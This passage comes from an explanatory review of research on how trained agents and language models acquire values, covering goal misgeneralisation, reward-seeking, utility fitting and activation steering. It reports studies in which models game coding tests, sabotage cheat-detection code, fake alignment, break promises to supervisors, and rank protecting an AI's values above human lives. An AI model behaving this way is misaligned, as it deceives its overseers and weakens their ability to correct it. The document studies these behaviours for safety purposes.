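| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

At the start of the second stage, a red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red. Its value has to rise by only another 0.7, which red and cross share equally, so cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Diamond keeps its 0.7 because nothing in the second stage changes it. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

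The full method also fits a matrix, S, which lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the rest. With the fitted matrix, about 67% of the value from training on a red cross goes to its shape, compared with 44% for a red diamond. This matches the preferences of the two agents described above.

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to all 298 agents. The next table compares the method with simpler versions. The error is the average KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes. The middle column shows the error on agents trained in two stages when the method was fitted only to agents trained in one stage.

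| Method | Error, all agents | Error, one stage to two | Correct preferred object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 79.0% |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 78.6% |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 71.7% |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

Accuracy rises to 87.7% under a measure that also counts how often the agent reaches neither object, but 79.0% is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 89.7% from agents' own choices. Earlier training matters, since predictions are much worse when they use only the last stage. The order of the stages matters far less on average, though it has a large effect on some agents.

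The method was easier to apply because Brown and Young knew in advance which features an object could have. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one training algorithm.

### Training on the situations an agent handles worst

Engineers could prevent goal misgeneralisation by training in situations where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different actions. But such situations may be rare, and engineers may not know which wrong goal to look for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for these situations automatically.

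In an example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the maximum, it may stop with this mouse, which will earn nothing in mazes where the cheese is never in the corner. They prove that this is possible whenever the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates. The proof doesn't establish how often it happens.

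Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best reward possible in a maze and the reward the agent actually gets:

regret = (best possible average reward) − (agent's average reward)

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all possible mixtures of mazes. A second program, the adversary, chooses mazes where the agent's regret is high. If the mouse ran to the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is 1, and the mouse would have to learn to find the cheese.

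The guarantee holds because, if the agent can see the whole maze, some policy does as well as possible in every maze and so has zero regret. If training gets within 0.02 of that result, the agent's regret is at most 0.02 on any mixture of those mazes, including the mixture it meets in use. An adversary that looked for low reward instead of high regret could keep choosing mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese. Regret in those mazes is zero, because no policy could do better.

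Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared minimax-regret training with ordinary training in three simulated worlds: the one with cheese in the corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Ordinary training worked only when revealing mazes made up about 10% of the total in the first and third worlds, and 1% in the second. With cheese in the corner, every version of minimax-regret training worked at 1%. The best version, which could edit mazes and had access to the highest possible reward in each, worked in all three worlds even when one training maze in 100,000 was revealing.

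But engineers rarely know the highest possible reward, so they have to estimate it from the best result the agent has achieved so far. This failed badly in the world with keys and chests. The agent learned to collect too many keys, and because it rarely did well by chance in the revealing mazes, the adversary underestimated its regret there. Ordinary training did better than the version that edited mazes using these estimates. The adversary also has to be able to reach revealing situations, so when the training data contained none, the method worked only if the edits could create them.

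A more important limit for learned value systems is that the guarantee assumes the reward is correct in the rare situations the adversary finds. A reward network trained on human comparisons is least reliable in those situations, so the adversary could train the agent thoroughly on the network's mistakes.

### Values that depend on context

In all these examples, the agent pursues something that went along with reward in training, such as a corner or a colour. Agents might also come to pursue reward itself. Alexander Turner argued against assuming this in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a van earns reward by braking for cyclists, training strengthens whatever calculation made it brake. Training could strengthen a calculation about the reward counter only if that calculation occurred and led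 to better actions, and a van that doesn't represent the counter cannot pursue a higher count.

Quintin Pope and Turner extended this idea in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They describe a value as a shard, a set of influences on decisions that past reward has shaped and that particular contexts activate. One shard might make the van slow down near a school, and another might make it hurry when a parcel is late. If the van were near a school and carrying a late parcel, both shards would affect its speed. On an empty road at night, the first might have no influence. An agent that maximised a single utility function would instead give safety and speed their proper weight everywhere.

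Brown and Young's agents partly fit this picture. They kept preferences that were no longer rewarded, and they didn't need a concept of reward to do so. But one score per object predicted most of their choices, as we would expect if their preferences were fairly coherent. The experiment can't show whether context activates an agent's values, because every test used the same kind of maze.

An agent that starts with many separate values may come to treat them as special cases of a simpler and broader one, a process Richard Ngo describes in *Value systematization* (2023). A self-driving van that slows down near schools, leaves room for cyclists and brakes for dogs might come to care about avoiding harm to living things. That would help it drive safely around the first horse it encounters. But the same three habits are also special cases of "do whatever gets a good rating", which would lead to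 much worse behaviour when nobody rates the trip.

Training only removes inconsistencies that reduce reward during training. A self-driving van could keep two contradictory habits for years if no road ever triggered both. People who expect training to produce coherent agents often point out that someone with inconsistent preferences can lose money by paying for a series of swaps that leaves them with what they started with. A broad rule also covers cases that a collection of habits misses. Coherence would be useful for these reasons, but training won't necessarily produce it.

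### When training favours reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers both models that pursue the grader's approval for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining.

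The main argument that training favours reward-seeking depends on the training tasks being varied. Suppose an agent can succeed at a task either through a habit specific to that kind of task or by working out what the grader will reward. Each round of training multiplies the weight of every strategy that works on that round's task by 1.1, and each habit starts with a thousand times the weight of the other strategy. If all 100 rounds use the same kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the ratio stays the same. If the rounds are split evenly among 20 kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit works in only five rounds and its weight grows by a factor of about 1.6. Working out what the grader will reward succeeds in all 100 rounds, so the weight of that strategy grows by a factor of about 13,800 and ends up more than eight times that of any habit.

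The essay *Physics of RL* makes this argument with a mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking dominates by the end of training if the training is varied enough, however rare it was at the start. A commenter adds the condition that learning on one task has to carry over to the others. Otherwise, working out what the grader rewards would be just another habit specific to each task. The commenter also suggests that explicit reasoning about reward might help a model find better strategies sooner, which would give reward-seeking a second advantage.

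There is some evidence that simple growth equations of this kind describe real training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows one from population genetics. In this equation, how a behaviour spreads depends on how common it already is and how much better than average it scores. The model's developers fitted one learning constant to a single run, then used the equation to predict changes in reward from the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. They compared these predictions with the results of 318 runs and report that changes to the reward accurately predicted the suppression of misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They report that tests on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models support it.

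Reward-seeking is hard to measure in a real model, because a model that pursues its grader's approval acts the same as one that pursues its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and its users. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which said that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write code in the style they were told the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

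The documents had to describe both preferences because, in earlier tests that described only one, models often assumed that everyone else shared it. A model could then follow the grader's taste out of a wish to please users. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

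They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents instead put users in conflict with the company's leadership, the model's preferences changed comparatively little over the run.

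Another test gave the model a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents said that the company's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore mostly lied when it believed that its developers wanted honesty and the grader rewarded results. It lied only 9% of the time in the other condition, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the low rate seems to depend on what the model thinks the grader rewards.

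Other models may not behave like this. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't undermine the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.

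None of this refutes Turner's central point. The early version of o3 was much less sensitive to the grader than the late one, as we would expect if a model may or may not learn to seek reward. Shard theorists can also treat reward-seeking as one more influence that certain contexts activate. Højmark and colleagues measure it separately for each kind of task, and suggest that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

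The claim that advanced models will rarely care about reward is harder to defend. The late version of o3 knew enough about graders to act on beliefs about them, and training on more varied tasks may strengthen this tendency. The evidence doesn't yet show that reward-seeking will come to control everything a model does, because the measurements cover a narrow set of tasks and that version of o3 had no safety training. But there is good reason to doubt that the usual fix for a wrong goal, adding training situations where the goal and the reward differ, would work on reward-seeking. It works for a mouse that runs to the corner, but a model that correctly predicts its grader gets full reward in those situations too.

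### How learned cheating spreads

Training can also reward cheating directly when a coding test has a loophole. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns in such cases. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that allowed those cheats. One cheat was to end the program with a success signal before the tests could fail.

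The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that had never earned a reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, in about half of its responses its private reasoning involved pretending to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks.

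MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked. Engineers can close the loopholes so that the model never learns to cheat, use more varied safety training, or tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost whenever it could, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The effect of rewarding cheating therefore depended heavily on whether the model had permission to cheat.

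One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text. Rewarding it for forbidden cheating makes it act more like a dishonest person, who would also lie and sabotage, while permitted cheating is more like playing a game. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives examples of how human-like these models can be, including that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

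Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that learning to exploit one grader may teach a model to pursue graders' approval more generally, an explanation compatible with the first. They tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, and found that its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. They also warn that inoculation prompting is only a partial remedy, citing a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which it could still lead to undesirable behaviour.

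Good behaviour can spread in the same way. When OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a model's ordinary training, the model became more truthful, more open to correction and more transparent. It also improved on dozens of evaluations of other conduct, including deception and reward hacking, even when the extra training covered only one subject. A model that had learned only what graders reward would also do well on many of those evaluations. But OpenAI also found that the model was harder to steer towards harm, which is stronger evidence that the training changed more than its test scores.

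## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

One score per object predicted most of a maze agent's choices between a few coloured shapes. Language models can compare any two outcomes that can be described in a sentence, and in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether one score per outcome could describe those choices too. They used 500 outcomes, including the gift of a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They asked 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They call measuring and changing such preferences "utility engineering".

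### From forced choices to utilities

Language models often favour one answer letter when a choice between two outcomes is close. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in these cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues therefore put each pair of outcomes to a model 20 times, ten times in each order. A model that always answers "A" then picks each outcome ten times, which gives an average preference of 50%. They interpret favouring one letter as the model's way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. But averaging would also help if the model simply had a bias towards one letter that decided close choices.

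The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each. A program selected 8,965 pairs, concentrating on outcomes that seemed nearly tied or had appeared in few comparisons so far.

To turn the answers into utilities, the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. The outcome with the higher draw wins, so

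P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a new vaccine has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.6, and a new national park has a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The gap between the means is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the model should choose the vaccine 84% of the time. If both spreads were twice as large, the figure would be 69%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores determines the probability on its own. A Thurstonian fit can also represent outcomes about which the model's choices are unusually erratic. With a mean and a spread for each of 500 outcomes, it has 1,000 numbers to adjust.

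### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes. These utilities correctly predicted which outcome GPT-4o preferred in 92.0% of the pairs left out of the fit, while utilities fitted to a program that answered at random were right in 50.3%. GPT-4o was also decisive, choosing its more frequent answer to a pair 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.7% for the random program.

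Larger models were more coherent by several measures. Fewer than 1% of their choices among three outcomes were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), compared with a quarter for random choices. Across the models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models also came closer to following the expected-utility rule for lotteries. Their utilities were also more alike, even across companies, perhaps because the companies train on overlapping text. Linear probes could recover the utilities from larger models' internal activations.

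These utilities predict a model's answers to open questions less well. When the researchers asked questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility in more than 60% of cases. That is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the utilities still failed to predict a large share of the answers.

### Reading off exchange rates

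To find how a model trades one good against another, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of each good and fitted a curve to its utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the quantity, such as the number of lives saved in one country, and a and b are fitted numbers. The quantities at which two goods have equal utility give the exchange rate between them. Suppose a is 0.5 for lives in each of two countries, and b is 1.15 higher for the second. One life in the second country is worth as much as N lives in the first when 0.5 ln N = 1.15, so N is about 10.

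This method estimated that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American lives. When the comparison used health-adjusted years of life, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some named people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

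Other results were mixed. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed, but also to outcomes that would give them coercive power. The first result does not show that models resist retraining, since the experiment only measured which future they said they would prefer.

The exact exchange rates are more sensitive to error than the rankings. In the example with two countries, an error of 0.2 in the gap between the curves would change the rate from 10 to about 7 or 15, because the rate depends exponentially on the gap. The rate can also vary with the quantity. If a were 0.6 for the second country instead of 0.5, one life there would still be worth 10 in the first, but 100 lives would be worth about 2,500, or 25 each.

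It is also unclear what the models were comparing. The prompt presented the outcomes as observations about the world, and the model had to say which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, so its answer can depend on what it assumes about the rest of the world. For example, Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that believes cancer has already been cured would assign little utility to news of a cure. They found little sign of such distortion in practice.

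### A simulated citizens' assembly

Engineers can try to replace a model's objectionable preferences with better ones. Mazeika and colleagues took the better preferences from a simulated citizens' assembly. A real assembly is a randomly selected group of people who discuss a contested issue. In the simulation, the model Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens for each question, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details taken from US census records. Each citizen cast one vote.

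They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the split. For one question, the loss was

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

where p is the share of citizens who chose outcome A, and P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of giving each answer. If four of the six chose A, the loss is lowest when the model answers "A" two thirds of the time. A second term anchored the model's activations on ordinary text, to preserve its other abilities.

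After training on about 10,200 questions, the model's choices matched the assembly's majority on 90.6% of 2,550 other questions, up from 73.2%. Its preferences on US policies also moved away from the tight cluster that most language models form. This is good evidence that engineers can change a model's forced choices with simple training. However, all the questions drew on one list of 373 outcomes, so the 90.6% is mainly evidence that the training carried over to new pairings of those outcomes. The target preferences came from a language model simulating American citizens, and Mazeika and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

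The effect on free answers is harder to judge. The small model gave its highest-utility option in 36.6% of open questions before training and 30.0% afterwards. Its utilities predicted its free answers poorly both times, so rewriting them may change its behaviour less than one would expect from the 90.6%.

### Stronger and weaker versions of an outcome

Philosophers often object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built such a test from outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, forming a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a recession might run from a deep, lasting slump to a brief, mild one. People and another model then checked the ladders, and 100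 remained.

Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step, so each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, a curve that dips from 0.50 at step four to 0.48 at step five fails, even if it rises at every other step. The table shows the share of curves that passed, for models tested both with and without reasoning before they answered.

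| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped all the GPT-5.4 models a great deal, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed on 60.0% of curves without reasoning. Companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

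When Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 (without reasoning) to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99.0% of the time. It failed only when it compared each step with something else.

The test is strict because passing requires six consecutive steps without a dip. Suppose a coherent model's true win rates on two neighbouring steps are 0.50 and 0.55. With 20 independent answers for each, the better step would score lower about 32% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness in answers, so chance probably explains fewer failures than this example suggests. Some neighbouring steps may also be too similar for a model to tell apart.

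A dip can occur even when the model's preferences are consistent. Suppose a statement has a mean utility of 0 and a spread of 0.6. Under the Thurstonian formula, step four, with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.8, beats the statement 84% of the time. Step five has a higher mean of 1.2 but a spread of 1.6, so it beats the statement only 76% of the time. The model still prefers both steps to the statement, so its preferences do not form a circle. They would if it preferred step four to the statement, the statement to step five, and step five to step four.

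Conversely, a model can pass without responding to the ladder. If it always chooses each of the seven steps over the statement, the curve is flat and counts as a pass. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, so its high scores may partly come from such passes.

Less strict measures gave much better results. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained 93% of the variation in a model's win rates. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple formula that predicts a choice from the step number and the opposing statement. Given one new case where the model chose the ladder's outcome and one where it did not, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time. With the step numbers shuffled, this fell to 66%. The models' choices therefore generally follow the strength of an outcome, but assigning each outcome a single utility does not reproduce them in detail.

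### The same choice in different tasks

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, changed the labels or put unrelated software logs before the questions, but none of these changes gave the model a different task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared these choices with those the models made when given only the question. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

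The study collected 1.2 million choices. About half concerned 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, AI systems and world events, and the rest compared countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. The country questions provided a check on ordinary noise. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, rewording the question in 10%, and changing the randomness of the answers in 5%.

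The broad order of the 50 outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two contexts (1 means an identical order). But this figure mostly reflects easy comparisons, such as between a nuclear war and a gift of money. For the average model, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The order was least stable among outcomes about animals, human lives and the model's own survival. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death, for deaths in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

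Trhlik and colleagues also measured exchange rates, defined as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" set to zero. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest ratio across the five contexts by the smallest. The median factor averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The value of a human life relative to a large sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89. These figures compare the two most extreme of the five contexts, so they overstate the usual shift. The typical factor between any two contexts was 1.55.

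Unlike the rate at which a model would swap American lives for Japanese ones, this ratio depends heavily on the zero point. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, and a new context lowers the utility of "no change" by 0.5 relative to everything else. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.67, although the gap between the two outcomes stays the same. The zero point doesn't affect Mazeika and colleagues' rate, which depends only on the quantities at which the model is indifferent, but that rate can be even more sensitive to context. If a is 0.5 in their curve, widening the gap between two countries from 1.15 to 1.5 would double the rate from 10 to 20. The 2.47-fold shift is therefore strong evidence against fixed exchange rates, but it doesn't show how far the ten-to-one rate would move.

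The results also do not show why the choices change. A model's preferences may differ between tasks, or it may be fitting its answers to what a teacher or a Reddit audience expects. Asking the bare question does not rule out the second explanation, because the model may also fit its answers to what a researcher wants to hear. Only the Reddit results differed more from those of the other contexts than the bare question's results did.

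### Stated amounts of money

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one utility function can explain a model's answers to two kinds of question. Utility is measured in money, with buying nothing as the zero point. Each prompt describes a user's preferences about flights, apartments or hotel rooms. One kind of question asks for the most the user would pay for an item. The other gives two items with prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

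If the same utility function produced both answers, they should satisfy

utility of an offer = worth of the item in dollars − price

Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $260 for a room that costs $200, and up to $400 for one that costs $300. The rooms would then leave the user $60 and $100 better off, so the second room's price could rise by $40 before the user became indifferent between them. If the model estimates that increase at $10 when asked directly, its two answers differ by $30. If it answers that the price would have to fall by $20, its recommendation also changes from the second room to the first.

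Ford and colleagues gave each item the utility that best fitted the models' answers, and averaged 15 answers to each question to reduce random variation. They tested six models on nine combinations of items and user descriptions. For five models, no utility function fitted the answers to any of the nine combinations closely enough for chance to explain the mismatch. For Qwen 3.6 27B, none did for four of the nine combinations.

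These errors were often small. For flights and apartments, the best utility function was typically off by 1.6–6.1% of the price ($8 to $18 for flights). For hotels the error was 18.9–44.9%, although the hotel test used only three rooms. The two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 41.7–87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1–12.5%. A shopping assistant would therefore usually recommend the same item whichever kind of question its designers used, but the dollar amounts it relied on could be badly wrong.

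A model can rank options consistently and still fail this test. If its answers put A $10 above B, B $10 above C, and A $50 above C, the order is consistent but the amounts don't add up. A forced-choice study that recorded only which option the model chose would not reveal the contradiction.

The experiment tests judgements made on another person's behalf, so it is only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences. It also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much they have already spent, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. People contradict themselves when they state what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues did not measure whether the models do so more often than people.

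### Which claims hold up

Mazeika and colleagues' most basic finding still holds. A language model's choices are far from random, and a utility function fitted to them predicts its other choices well in the same setting. The broad order in which a model ranks outcomes also persists across tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, reached a similar conclusion after asking 106 models questions based on surveys of human values. The answers shifted with small changes in wording but varied around a stable centre. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a model's values as a distribution that depends on its weights, the prompt and its reasoning.

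Mazeika and colleagues found convincing evidence that coherence grows with scale across models ranging from very small ones to GPT-4o. But the ladder results suggest that this trend doesn't continue steadily among more capable models, or at least that it depends on how strictly we measure coherence.

Claims about exchange rates have lost the most support. The claim that GPT-4o trades ten American lives for one Japanese life is best read as a summary of its answers to one kind of question. This is only partly reassuring, because a model's preferences can be worse in another context. For example, an evaluator who asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question without added context would have missed its preference for protecting an AI's values over a human life.

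### Making context part of the utility

A defender of fitted utilities can reply that preferences can depend on context without being incoherent. For example, people want an umbrella more when it rains. Formally, we can replace U(outcome) with U(outcome, context), which is still a utility function, and fit separate numbers for each context. As long as a model's choices are consistent within each context, they satisfy the usual conditions.

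The reply is mathematically correct, but it gives up much of what made the original claim interesting. Writing a school essay doesn't change how good it is to save a life the way rain changes how useful an umbrella is. If any difference in the prompt can count as a new context, almost any pattern of choices will fit some utility function, so we learn little about the model from a good fit. Predicting the model's choices among 500 outcomes in five contexts also requires fitting 5,000 numbers instead of 1,000, and those numbers still don't cover a sixth context.

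An agent with such a utility can also lose money through trades, like someone with circular preferences. If it values an hour of computing time at $2 while writing news and $5 while writing for Reddit, someone could buy the hour for $3 during the first task and sell it back for $4 during the second.

The reply is also less plausible for the other two tests. The ladder test kept the task and the wording of the question the same. The price test kept the user and the items the same and changed only the form of the question. To defend the utility function in the price test, one would have to treat each form of question as a separate context. A model's estimate of what a user would pay would then imply nothing about which of two offers it would choose for that user.

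A compromise is to write the utility as a shared part plus a correction:

U(outcome, context) = U(outcome) + d(outcome, context)

The stable broad order suggests that the shared part accounts for most large differences between outcomes. The corrections may also follow patterns, since all five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested shifted towards poorer countries when writing a video script. If engineers could predict the corrections from a description of the task, the original claim would regain much of its usefulness. Until then, engineers who retrain a model to weigh lives equally when asked a bare question will have to test it again in each task they plan to give it.

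## Where value information sits in a network and whether it controls action

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' choices and found that linear probes could recover those utilities from larger models' activations. These activations therefore contain information about which outcomes the models will favour, but probing alone cannot show whether that information helps to produce the choices. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the choices change too.

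### Reading activations and changing them

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a list of numbers, the activations, and each layer adds something to the list. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the list has 5,376 entries and passes through 62 layers. A linear probe is a weighted sum that estimates some quantity from the activations x at one layer:

estimate = w · x + b

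Researchers fit w and b to examples for which they already know the quantity. A reward model's last layer computes its score in the same way, but that layer is part of the network, while a probe only reads the network's activations.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

new x = x + αv

Here v is a direction, a list of numbers as long as x, and α is the strength. Researchers can use the probe's own weights as v, or a difference in means, which is the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another. If the model's choices change, the direction affects choice. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes such a direction as a "control handle", and adds that more evidence is needed to show that the model's own computation uses it.

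### Why a readable quantity can be idle

A probe can predict a value perfectly from activations that have no effect on the agent's actions. Suppose a delivery van's network has two activations. When a route's safety rises by 1, the first rises by 1 and the second by 3. The second also varies with the weather, while the first depends only on safety, so a probe for safety will put all its weight on the first. But if later layers choose the route from the second activation, steering along the probe's direction changes only the first and has no effect on the route.

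People's appetite for risk depends on whether an earlier gain or loss is still on paper or has been settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) took the difference in mean activations between these two cases at layer 18 of the small model Gemma 3 4B. The resulting direction separated paper outcomes from settled ones, even in new prompts. But when they steered the model along it while the model chose how much to bet, the median change in the bet was zero at all five strengths they tried.

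A more accurate probe can be less effective for steering a model. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, a 2026 paper on Llama-3.1-70B, a probe perfectly separated the model's states under code headings from those under reasoning headings. Steering with this probe reduced average tool use to 1.235, compared with 1.755 for a probe fitted to shuffled labels. Steering with the difference between the mean states under the two types of heading reduced it to 0.235.

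Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such gaps by writing the effect of a small steering step as a product of three factors:

- *Capacity* is how much movement along the direction changes the model's output at all.
- *Responsiveness* depends on how likely the model already is to express the concept. If that probability is p, responsiveness is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for an even choice and 0.03 when p is one in a thousand.
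- *Alignment* is how far the change in output favours the concept over everything else.

In four models, the output was sensitive mainly to a few directions, numbering about 1% of the available dimensions. Differences in means had 26% more capacity than probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

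### A vector for preferences

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an evaluative representation, one that tracks how favourable something is to the model rather than what it is like. For example, calling an ice cream "good" evaluates it, while calling it "cold" describes it.

They showed Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and asked each model which one it would complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations near the end of each prompt. On tasks left out of training, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic, such as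 coding, out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

A probe could predict the utilities by recognising the kind of task, since the models usually prefer harmless requests to harmful ones. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into numbers describing its content. This probe predicted the utilities less accurately, and the gap widened when they left out whole topics.

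In a stricter test, Gilg and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed the preference. They gave the models a ten-sentence biography to adopt and varied one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

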